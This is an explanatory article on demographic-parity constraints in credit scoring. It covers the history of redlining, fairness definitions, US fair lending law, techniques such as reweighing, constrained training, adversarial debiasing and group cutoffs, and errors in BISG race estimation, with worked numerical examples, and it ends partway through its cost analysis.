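# Equal-Outcome Constraints in Credit Models: Effect on Redlining, Cost in Accuracy and Profit, and Legal Risk

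## Redlining, credit models and the meaning of equal outcomes

Redlining is the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, even when they would qualify on their own record. From the 1930s until the 1960s, it kept federally insured mortgages out of the neighborhoods where most Black city residents in the United States lived. Congress outlawed it in 1968. Many lenders have since adopted statistical models that use an application to estimate how likely the borrower is to default. These models can reproduce the old pattern even when their data doesn't include race or sex. One proposed remedy is an equal-outcome constraint, which requires the model to approve the same share of applicants in each group, exactly or within a set tolerance. There is dispute over whether this would prevent redlining, what it would cost lenders, and whether it is legal.

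### From the 1930s to the fair lending statutes

Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation in 1933 to refinance mortgages that were in trouble because of the Depression. A year later it created the Federal Housing Administration to insure new mortgages from private lenders. The Corporation is better remembered because, from 1935, its staff mapped more than 200 cities and shaded the lowest-rated neighborhoods red. In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) report that almost all the Black residents of those cities lived in red areas, as did half of the White residents of the major cities.

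The maps may have had less effect than is commonly believed. Fishback and colleagues located more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, including every loan that the Corporation made or the Administration insured there up to 1940. The Corporation had lent throughout each city, and to Black homeowners nearly in proportion to their numbers. It had also finished 90 percent of its refinancing before the mapping began. The Administration had largely excluded the low-income districts where most Black borrowers lived, and this pattern hardly changed after the maps were made. Other economists attribute lasting harm to the maps. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) presents research that found a causal effect on neighborhoods. If both findings hold, the maps must have affected neighborhoods through something other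 than the two agencies' own lending. The most obvious explanation is that private lenders used them, but Fishback and colleagues consider the evidence that private lenders had access to the maps in the 1930s extremely weak.

The Administration justified its exclusions as a judgment about risk. The law required each insured loan to be "economically sound", and the agency's staff concluded that no loan could be, over a term of 15 or 20 years, if Black people lived in the neighborhood or might move there (Federal Reserve History, *Redlining*). Its 1938 Underwriting Manual, excerpted by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022), told underwriters to check a property's surroundings for "incompatible racial and social groups" to predict whether those groups would move in. Fishback and colleagues cite later research that found that racial transition did lower property values at the time, and they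 think the agency's own refusals probably deepened the effect. Savings and loan associations, whose leaders shared the same prejudices, still lent in places the Administration avoided, adjusting the down payment and the length of the loan to the risk they saw.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination in housing and mortgage lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans it in any credit transaction, on grounds that include race, sex and age. Two other statutes support these bans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes lenders publish data on individual mortgages, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires banks to serve low- and moderate-income areas. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the 1968 and 1974 acts forbid lenders to discriminate.

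In enforcing these laws, the Federal Reserve defines redlining as unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of the race or another protected characteristic of the people who live in an area. Researchers on algorithms use the word more loosely. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes "an algorithmic variant of redlining" in which a lender's risk estimates are systematically wrong for some group, even though the lender has not mapped out areas to avoid and does not intend to discriminate. A remedy for one kind of redlining may not work for the other.

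### How a credit model reaches a decision

A lender builds a credit model from its past loans. For each loan, it has data from the application, such as income, debts and payment history, and a record of whether the borrower repaid. Some online lenders add thousands of other variables. The lender fits the model by finding the combination of inputs that best predicts default, then uses it to estimate each new applicant's probability of default. Analysts often evaluate the model by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random repayer as less risky than a random defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

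Approval follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the lender gains G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, the loan makes money on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even repayment rate. With a gain of $100 and a loss of $900, it is 90 percent, so the lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is under 10 percent. A higher interest rate raises G, which lowers the break-even repayment rate. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied fully automates approval and pricing, and it sets a target return that rises with the share of the principal it expects to lose. To estimate that share, it multiplies the chance of default in each period by the unpaid balance minus whatever it could recover, adds up the results and divides by the original loan.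 An overestimate of someone's risk can therefore lead the lender to deny the loan or charge too high a rate.

### How a model without race can still disadvantage a group

Most of these models are group-blind, which means that, unlike group-aware models, they do not use race or sex as an input when they score an applicant. A group-blind model can still produce worse outcomes for one group in several ways.

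A credit model can reproduce redlining through proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. In a segregated city, ZIP code is one example. It may predict default for reasons unrelated to race, such as the closure of a large local employer. But it may also gain weight in the model because it stands in for race, which correlates with default through differences in wealth. A prosperous Black applicant is then scored partly on the average of the neighbors. Deleting the ZIP code may not help. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) observes that other inputs can encode the same information redundantly, and that a flexible model can piece it together from many variables that each reveal little.

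A model that learns from historical records can also inherit the disadvantages recorded in them. A lender learns who repays only from the people it approved. If it turned down most applicants from one district, it has few cases that could show those refusals were mistaken, and its next model is trained on data with the same gap. When an applicant has a thin credit file, with only two or three entries, the model has little to go on and predicts a repayment rate close to the average for everyone with a similar file. If that average is below the break-even rate, the lender refuses the whole group, including the many who would have repaid.

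Even with plentiful and accurate data, a single model can misestimate risk when it applies one group's patterns to another. The model fits one relation between the inputs and default, and that relation mostly reflects whichever group supplied most of the loans. Coots and colleagues raise the possibility that two borrowers with identical incomes may differ in whether relatives could cover a missed payment. A model with no data on family support has to treat the two alike, so it overstates the risk of one and understates the risk of the other. Which group this disadvantages is an empirical question. In their audit of a fintech lender, Coots and colleagues found that a blind model overestimated risk for women but underestimated it for Black borrowers.

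Better records would help with the thin files, and a new variable might distinguish between the two borrowers with equal incomes. An equal-outcome constraint instead acts on each group's total number of approvals, regardless of what caused the gap.

### Four definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, A is an applicant's group, S is the predicted risk of default, and a and b are any two groups. Ŷ is 1 for an approval, and Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. The first three formulas follow Grazioso and colleagues.

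Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among those who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for those who would default, so that the lender makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

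Calibration concerns the score. People with the same predicted risk should default at the same rate, whatever their group:

P(Y = 0 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 0 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

Coots and colleagues use a stricter version, in which that common rate must also match the predicted risk. For example, of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent, 10 percent should default.

Of the four, only demographic parity is an equal-outcome constraint, because it requires equal approval rates regardless of who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare approval rates only among applicants with the same repayment outcome, and calibration does not constrain approvals. The difference appears when the groups have different base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of all its applicants who would repay. For example, a lender that can foresee repayment perfectly might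 have two groups of 100 applicants, with 80 future repayers in group a and 60 in group b. The table compares its unconstrained decisions with one way of equalizing approvals at 70 per group.

| | Group a, unconstrained | Group b, unconstrained | Group a, equalized | Group b, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Repayers approved | 80 of 80 | 60 of 60 | 70 of 80 | 60 of 60 |
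| Defaulters approved | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 40 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80 of 80 | 60 of 60 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |

The unconstrained lender makes no errors and satisfies every definition except demographic parity. To satisfy demographic parity too, it has to refuse ten people in group a who would repay and lend to ten in group b who would not. No real model predicts repayment perfectly, and a real lender would mostly be swapping borderline applicants, so the example exaggerates the loss from each swap.

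The argument for still using demographic parity is that Y, which the other definitions rely on, may be untrustworthy. Grazioso and colleagues recommend demographic parity when the true outcome is unavailable or unreliable, and they warn that criteria which condition on the outcome can perpetuate any bias in it. How far this applies to credit is debatable. Repayment is a financial fact rather than someone's opinion of the borrower, so it is a sounder measure than, say, a supervisor's rating. But lenders influence repayment, because a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. A group's base rate of repayment may also reflect decades without access to cheap credit.

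A lender can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration by keeping a calibrated score and setting a different cutoff for each group to equalize approval rates. Two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group. But when base rates differ, the lender cannot equalize approval rates and also make the chance of repayment the same across groups for both approved and refused applicants. A group's base rate equals the share approved times the repayment rate of the approved, plus the share refused times the repayment rate of the refused. If all of those quantities matched across the groups, the base rates would match too.

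Parity also applies only to group totals, so a lender can satisfy it and still redline. A lender could approve equal shares of Black and White applicants across a city and still refuse everyone in one Black district, provided it approved enough Black applicants elsewhere. Grazioso and colleagues discuss the general problem as "fairness gerrymandering", where a model can treat Black applicants and women equally well on average and still treat Black women badly. The lender could count each combination of race and district as a separate group, but many of those groups would have too few applicants for a reliable approval rate.

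### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths convention

US fair lending law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, such as demanding a larger deposit from Black applicants. In the view of Coots and colleagues, a lender would also commit disparate treatment if it used race as an input only to make its risk estimates more accurate. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Black and colleagues report that courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In 2026, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act.

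A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps, which Knappenberger (2026) lists for employment law in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The plaintiff first identifies a specific policy and shows that it causes a significant statistical disparity. The defendant must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another policy or model that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity.

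Suppose a credit model counts the years an applicant has spent at the current address, which lowers approvals for Black applicants. The lender would answer that short stays predict default. The plaintiff might reply with a second model that drops the variable, predicts default about as well and narrows the gap. At the same point, the plaintiff could offer a model built under an equal-outcome constraint as the alternative the lender should have used. The second step, the lender's defense, is demanding in credit cases. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in lending outcomes. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), for instance, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that competitive "market forces" explained the difference in loan terms between Black and White borrowers.

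The usual measure of the disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a reference group, such as men or White applicants. Under demographic parity, the ratio is 1. The unconstrained lender in the table has a ratio of 60 to 80, or 0.75. Many analysts would flag it because they treat anything below 0.8 as a warning.

That threshold comes from employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Even there it is a rule of thumb, because smaller differences "may nevertheless constitute adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Neither of the two lending statutes contains such a number, and a lender with a ratio of 0.85 has no safe harbor.

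The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind their interpretive portions in November 2026 but had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. The commission said that rescinding those portions would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

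The ratio is a crude measure. Approval rates of 95 and 80 percent give 0.84, which passes, although the second group is refused four times as often. Rates of 5 and 3.9 percent give 0.78, which fails, although the gap is only about one percentage point. A low ratio may also reflect real differences in creditworthiness, which is why Coots and colleagues consider it weak evidence of discrimination. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so they have to estimate it before they can compare groups. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), infers race from surname and address. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can substantially understate racial disparities.

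## How an equal-approval constraint is built into a credit model

A lender can impose an equal-outcome constraint by adjusting the historical data before fitting the model, by changing how the model is fitted, or by changing the cutoffs that turn its scores into approvals. All three approaches require the lender to know which group at least some past applicants belong to. Only some methods also require the group of each new applicant. The methods differ considerably in how reliably they close the gap in approval rates between groups.

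### An example with two groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and can sort them correctly into four bands by their probability of repayment. A repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 40, so the break-even repayment rate is 40 / (10 + 40), or 80 percent.

| Probability of repayment | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
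| 95% | 7.50 | 400 | 200 |
| 85% | 2.50 | 300 | 200 |
| 75% | −2.50 | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | −10.00 | 100 | 300 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves the top two bands. It approves 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.57, and makes a profit of 5,750.

If the lender reaches parity by cutting A's approvals, it refuses the 300 people in A's 85 percent band and gives up 2.50 on each. That costs 750, or 13 percent of its profit. If it raises B's approvals instead, it lends to the 300 people in B's 75 percent band and loses 2.50 on each, which also costs 750. Any common approval rate between 40 and 70 percent costs the same, because the two bands are equally far from break-even. The lender therefore has no financial reason to prefer one of these rates, but the choice affects applicants. Cutting A's approvals denies credit to 255 people who would have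 repaid, while raising B's extends credit to 225 more people who repay and 75 who default.

Requiring only a four-fifths ratio costs less. The lender can keep approving 700 people in A and raise approvals in B to 560. This adds 160 loss-making loans, which cost 400 in total, or 7 percent of profit. Cutting approvals in A to 500 would also satisfy the ratio but would cost 500. These figures assume the lender can apply different rules to A and B.

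### Before training: reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from the problem that deleting a protected characteristic from the data often leaves the disparity in place. They call this "the redlining effect". Their remedy is to give each past case a weight, so that group and outcome become statistically independent in the weighted data. A case from group a with outcome y gets the weight

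W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Kamiran and Calders give an example in which five men and five women apply for a job, and the employer accepts four of the men and two of the women. If sex made no difference, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the cases. They make up 20 percent, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Each accepted man gets 0.75, each rejected man 2 and each rejected woman 0.67. The learning software then counts every case by its weight. For software that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some cases and drop others to match the weights.

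The lender needs to know each past borrower's group to calculate the weights, but it does not need to know a new applicant's group.

Reweighing equalizes the outcome the model learns from, which in credit is usually repayment. Equal repayment rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal approvals. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the example are past borrowers, of whom 845 in A and 765 in B repaid. The formula gives weights of 0.95 to A's repayers, 1.26 to A's defaulters, 1.05 to B's repayers and 0.83 to B's defaulters. The weighted repayment rate is then 80.5 percent in both groups. But a group-blind model fitted to the weighted data still puts the 85 percent band at 84 percent and the 75 percent band at 75 percent. With break-even at 80 percent, the lender makes the same decisions as before. Even a group-aware model would put B's 75 percent band at 79 percent, just too low for approval,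 so the approval gap remains 30 points with either model.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues compared several methods in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), using data about incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Reweighing gave efficient combinations of accuracy and parity but often left a substantial disparity.

Kamiran and Calders also tested a more drastic method, which they call massaging, that changes some of the recorded outcomes until the groups' rates match. In the example, the lender would have to record 40 of B's defaulters as repayers and 40 of A's repayers as defaulters. It would then use those false records to estimate risk.

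### During training: a constrained loss

Agarwal and colleagues' own method builds the requirement into the fitting. An ordinary fitting procedure looks for the model h with the smallest error, err(h), which is the share of cases it predicts wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues look for the smallest error among models that keep each group's approval rate close to the overall rate:

minimize err(h) subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ ε, for every group a

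Here X is the information about an applicant, h(X) = 1 means approval, and ε is the tolerance. A lender can replace the error rate with a measure that counts a default as four times as costly as rejecting an applicant who would have repaid, as in the example.

Most fitting software has no way to take such a limit directly. The standard solution in mathematics is to turn the limit into a price, which gives the Lagrangian form:

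L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ λₖ (vₖ(h) − ε), with every λₖ ≥ 0

Each group contributes two terms to the sum, one for an approval rate above the overall rate and one for a rate below it. In each term, the violation vₖ is how far the group's rate departs from the overall rate in that direction, and λₖ is the penalty per unit of violation. If the values of λₖ are set correctly, the model with the lowest error plus penalties is also the most accurate one that respects the limit.

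Agarwal and colleagues find the prices by repeating three steps:

1. At the current prices, calculate what it would cost to refuse or approve each past applicant. Refusal costs 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 otherwise. Approval costs 1 if the applicant defaulted, plus an adjustment for the applicant's group, λₐ/pₐ − Σλ. In this adjustment λₐ is the group's net price, pₐ is its share of the data, and the sum runs over all groups.
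2. Convert the costs into labels and weights, and pass them to any ordinary learning program that accepts weights. It returns the best model at those prices.
3. Raise the price of each limit that the latest model breaks, lower the others, and start again.

The method is called a reduction because it reduces a constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones. The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and one of them, drawn at random, decides each application.

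The example shows why the method needs a mixture of models. Suppose the lender adds a charge to every loan in A and an equal subsidy to every loan in B. No decision changes while the charge is below 2.50. Once it exceeds 2.50, A's 85 percent band becomes unprofitable and B's 75 percent band becomes profitable, so the approval rates flip to 40 percent in A and 70 percent in B. The models with and without this change both have a 30-point gap in approval rates, but in opposite directions. If the lender chooses between the two models by coin toss for each applicant, it approves 55 percent of each group, at the same cost of 750 as before.

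For lenders that don't want to use a random draw to decide applications, Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which tries many penalty weights for unequal approval rates and keeps the single best model. The search varies only one weight when there are two groups, but three when there are four, which they consider too much computation.

The limit is exact only for the training data. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for new applicants it holds to within a sampling error. For most types of model, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases in the group, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100 past borrowers than for one with 10,000.

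This method requires the lender to know each past applicant's group, but the finished model can be group-blind. Making it group-blind may be expensive. Suppose the lender in the example has a group-blind model whose only input is the repayment band. The model must treat A and B alike within each band, so it can equalize approval rates only by favoring the bands in which B is more common. The most profitable way to do this is to approve the 95 and 75 percent bands and a random half of the 60 percent band, and to refuse the 85 percent band. This approves 65 percent of each group, but it refuses safer applicants in favor of riskier ones and reduces profit by 78 percent, to 1,250.

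A real model has more inputs, and some are proxies for group membership. If a ZIP code or type of bank account indicates that an applicant probably belongs to B, the model can use it to favor B within each band, and the cost falls toward 750. A group-blind model under an equal-outcome constraint can therefore reach parity at low cost only to the extent that it can infer the group. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this difficulty in their experiments, because they gave every method the protected characteristic as an input.

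Adversarial debiasing also acts during training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. One, the predictor, estimates the outcome. The other, the adversary, estimates the applicant's group from the predictor's output. Each training step moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

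L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The first term improves the prediction. The second term, the projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A, removes any part of that improvement that would also make the group easier to guess. The third makes the group harder to guess, with a strength α that the developer chooses. If the adversary's guesses are no better than guesses based only on group sizes, the predictor's output contains no information about group, which is demographic parity.

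The same paper uses a small artificial dataset to show how this changes a model. An ordinary logistic regression, which combines its inputs into a weighted sum, gave a weight of 0.7 to both a noisy measurement u and group membership r. After adversarial training, the sum was roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Members of the group with r = 1 had higher measurements on average, and the negative weight on r canceled that advantage. They therefore needed a higher measurement than members of the other group to get the same score.

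This method also requires knowing which group each past applicant belongs to, but using group as an input at decision time is optional. It works only for models that learn by making small adjustments to numerical weights, such as logistic regression and neural networks, so it can't be used with ordinary decision trees. The proof that it achieves parity assumes that both models settle on a stable solution, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice.

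### After training: group-specific cutoffs

The last option leaves the model unchanged. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) take a finished score and choose a separate cutoff for each group. For demographic parity, the lender picks a common approval rate, finds the cutoff that produces it in each group, and calculates the profit. It repeats this for other rates and keeps the most profitable one.

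The result closely resembles a constrained loss with group as an input. In the example, a charge of 2.50 on each loan in A raises A's break-even repayment rate from 80 to 85 percent, and a subsidy of 2.50 on each loan in B lowers B's to 75 percent. A lender could apply those two cutoffs directly and use a lottery for applicants who fall exactly on them. When credit scores have many distinct values, the lottery is mostly unnecessary for parity. Equalized odds can still require one because it has to match two error rates at once.

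Hardt and colleagues applied cutoff adjustment to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. Parity moved the cutoffs further from their profit-maximizing positions than equal opportunity did. They also prove that adjusting cutoffs can be as good as any other method if the original score is the best possible estimate from all the inputs, including group, but real scores don't meet that condition. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, cutoff adjustment removed the disparity almost completely but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training.

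The lender needs data on group membership both to set a cutoff for each group and to apply the right cutoff to each new applicant. Separate cutoffs are therefore the most visible form of unequal treatment, whether or not they are lawful.

A lender can check parity without repayment records. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) fit a model on cases with known outcomes and then adjust it on a second sample without outcomes. A lender could include the people it refused in that second sample, even though its historical data don't show whether they would have repaid.

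Software for adjusting cutoffs is freely available, but its results can be misleading. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used tool, ThresholdOptimizer, on data from seven independent sources. One was Lending Club, an online lender, whose borrowers Narla grouped by income. Before the adjustment, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. Afterward the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every quartile, although only 20 percent of the borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that acted on these predictions would have equalized approvals by refusing many more people in every group. The constraint may not be the only cause, since Narla also set the tool to maximize a different measure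 of accuracy from the original model's.

Narla found two further problems that a lender could easily reproduce. The first came from choosing the cutoffs on the same data that trained the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on that data are a poor guide to its scores on new cases. On a dataset of school results, cutoffs chosen this way widened the gap between boys and girls from 0.24 to 0.36. When Narla chose them on held-out data, the gap was 0.007. The second problem was that very small groups, such as the single Native American defendant in one test set, determined the measured gap between the highest and lowest rates.

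### Tolerances and partial constraints

A tolerance makes any of these constraints cheaper. In the example, each percentage point of the gap the lender closes costs 25, so closing all 30 points costs 750 and closing 20 costs 500.

In Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the tolerance ε limits the distance between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of data sheets on these methods, warns that two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can therefore be 2ε apart. A tolerance of 0.05 would let the example lender approve 60 percent of A and 50 percent of B, a ratio of 0.83, but it would also allow rates of 12 and 2 percent, a ratio of 0.17. A tolerance in percentage points gives little protection to a lender that approves few applicants, and such a lender would do better to limit the ratio.

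A lender must also decide how much of the score range the constraint should cover. If it covers only approvals at one cutoff, a lender that prices loans by risk, like the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, could satisfy it and still charge approved borrowers in one group much higher interest rates. The lender could instead require the whole distribution of scores to match across groups. Adversarial debiasing aims to do this, because the adversary's input is the score rather than the approval decision. But this changes the scores of people who are far from any cutoff and makes the model somewhat less accurate.

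Charpentier and colleagues propose a middle course. The lender chooses a few scores that matter, z₁ to z_M, and requires the same share of every group to fall at or below each one:

P(S ≤ zₘ | A = a) = ℓₘ, for every group a and every chosen score zₘ

If S is the predicted risk of default, z₁ might be the highest risk at which the lender offers its best interest rate and z₂ the highest risk it accepts at all. Then ℓ₁ is the share of each group that gets the best rate and ℓ₂ is the share that gets a loan. To find the adjusted score y for an applicant from group a with an original score s, Charpentier and colleagues minimize

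πₐ(y − s)² + Σ λₐ,ₘ 1[y ≤ zₘ]

The first term penalizes moving the score, in proportion to the group's share of applicants, πₐ. The second is again a set of weights, which apply when the adjusted score is at or below a chosen point. Because this term changes only at those points, most applicants keep essentially their original score, and some of those near a chosen point move just across it. If the original scores were calibrated, only the ones that move lose calibration. This method requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time. Charpentier and colleagues also cite He and colleagues (2025), who apply a constraint during training to only part of the score range, such as the region where decisions are most contested.

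### BISG and its errors

All these methods assume that the lender knows which group its past applicants belong to. For race, most lenders outside the mortgage market have only BISG estimates, which give the probability that a person with surname s, living in area g, belongs to racial group r. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, state the formula as

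P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′. The first factor, the racial makeup of people with that surname, usually comes from census tables. The second is the share of the racial group's whole population that lives in the area. For example, suppose that 40 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The two products are in the ratio 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 1.2 to 0.6, so the applicant has a 67 percent probability of being Black.

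The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Xin and colleagues point out that this is often false, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other.

The estimates are accurate enough for some purposes but not others. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG, cites an overall error rate of 15.1 percent among Florida voters. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of the people it labeled Black, 74 percent were Black and 22 percent were White. It also labeled 32 percent of all Black voters as White. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, the correlation between a BISG-based indicator of minority status and mortgage applicants' own reports was 0.573. The study calls this high, but a lender that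 uses the indicator to choose each applicant's cutoff could still apply the wrong one to many people.

Even random errors in group labels weaken a constraint considerably. Suppose the lender in the example mislabels 20 percent of each group, regardless of risk. Its label "A" then covers 800 people from A and 200 from B, and its label "B" covers the reverse. Without a constraint, it would approve 64 percent of those labeled A and 46 percent of those labeled B, and would see a gap of 18 points instead of 30. To close the apparent gap, it could make 180 extra loans in the 75 percent band of those labeled B, but some of these would go to people who belong to A. The true approval rates would be about 73 percent in A and 55 percent in B. The lender's records would show equal approval rates, while the true gap would still be 17 points and the ratio 0.76, below four-fifths.

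Actual errors are not random, which makes their effect harder to predict. BISG relies on addresses, so it is more likely to mislabel a Black applicant in a mostly White suburb than one in a mostly Black district, and the two may also differ in income and credit history. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with average car insurance premiums for the North Carolina voters. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mislabeling alone would have reduced the measured difference to $1.71. But the errors were also related to neighborhood conditions that affect premiums, and the difference measured with estimated race was $3.42. Research by Greenwald and colleagues, cited in *STRATA*, found that errors in estimated race can bias the measured approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43 percent.

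A lender that equalizes approval rates between BISG groups would direct some of the extra credit to districts where many Black people live, including to White residents of those districts. This may help counter geographic redlining, but it would do less for Black applicants who live elsewhere, many of whom the lender would count as White.

Better statistical methods can reduce some of the error that comes from estimating race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) finds that the measured disparity depends on how high a probability the analyst requires before assigning someone to a group, and proposes using the probabilities as weights instead. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but does not remove the bias. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that estimated race alone is generally not enough to determine the true disparity, however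 large the dataset. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) calculate how far a model that satisfies a constraint on noisy group labels can violate it on the true groups. They then train models to satisfy the constraint on the true groups despite the noise.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, add a small sample of people whose race is known. They compare two estimates of the disparity. One averages the decisions, weighted by each person's probability of belonging to the group. The other is the slope when they regress decisions on that probability. If D is the true disparity, B is 1 for true members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and b is the estimated probability, then in a large sample

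weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance measures whether, among people with the same estimated probability, true members of the group get more or fewer approvals than others. The second measures whether, among people of the same true group, approvals rise or fall with the estimated probability. When both covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate. In the example with random labeling errors, the weighted estimate is 11 points. The regression estimate equals the true disparity, 30 points, because the second covariance is zero.

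To train a model, Elzayn and colleagues cap the regression estimate over the whole dataset and use the small sample to ensure that both covariances have the required sign, so that the cap also limits the true disparity. On voter data, their bounds on the disparity were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods, and their trained models lost up to 5 percentage points less accuracy at the same level of disparity. A lender would still need to obtain the small sample, for instance through a voluntary survey or by matching applicants to public records that list race.

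## What mathematical analysis shows about benefits and costs

If a lender's risk estimates are as good as they can be, an equal-outcome constraint that changes its decisions will reduce its profit. Both the reason and the rough size of the loss follow from the arithmetic of a loan. The benefit to borrowers is less certain, because extra lending can raise or lower a group's credit scores, and equalizing approvals can leave redlining in place.

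### Why parity requires separate cutoffs

Let c stand for the break-even repayment rate, L / (G + L). The expected profit on a loan to someone who repays with probability p is then

(G + L)(p − c)

The applicant's group does not appear in the formula, so without a constraint the most profitable rule is a single cutoff at c for everyone.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the best rule under parity has a separate cutoff for each group. They study pretrial detention, but the argument works equally well for loans. Suppose a lender has to approve 60 percent of each group. Its best choice is to approve the 60 percent of each group who are most likely to repay, so each group's cutoff is the repayment probability of its riskiest approved applicant. If one group has fewer safe applicants, the lender has to accept riskier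 ones to reach 60 percent, so that group gets a lower cutoff.

The lender also has to choose the common approval rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that it should raise the rate until the profit on the next applicant from one group no longer covers the loss on the next applicant from the other. If t is a group's cutoff and w is its share of all applicants, this happens when

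w₁(t₁ − c) + w₂(t₂ − c) = 0

One cutoff ends up above break-even and the other below it, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further. If the groups make up 82 and 18 percent of applicants, the smaller group's cutoff moves about 4.6 times as far. Separate cutoffs are still the best rule when the constraint has a tolerance or the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*

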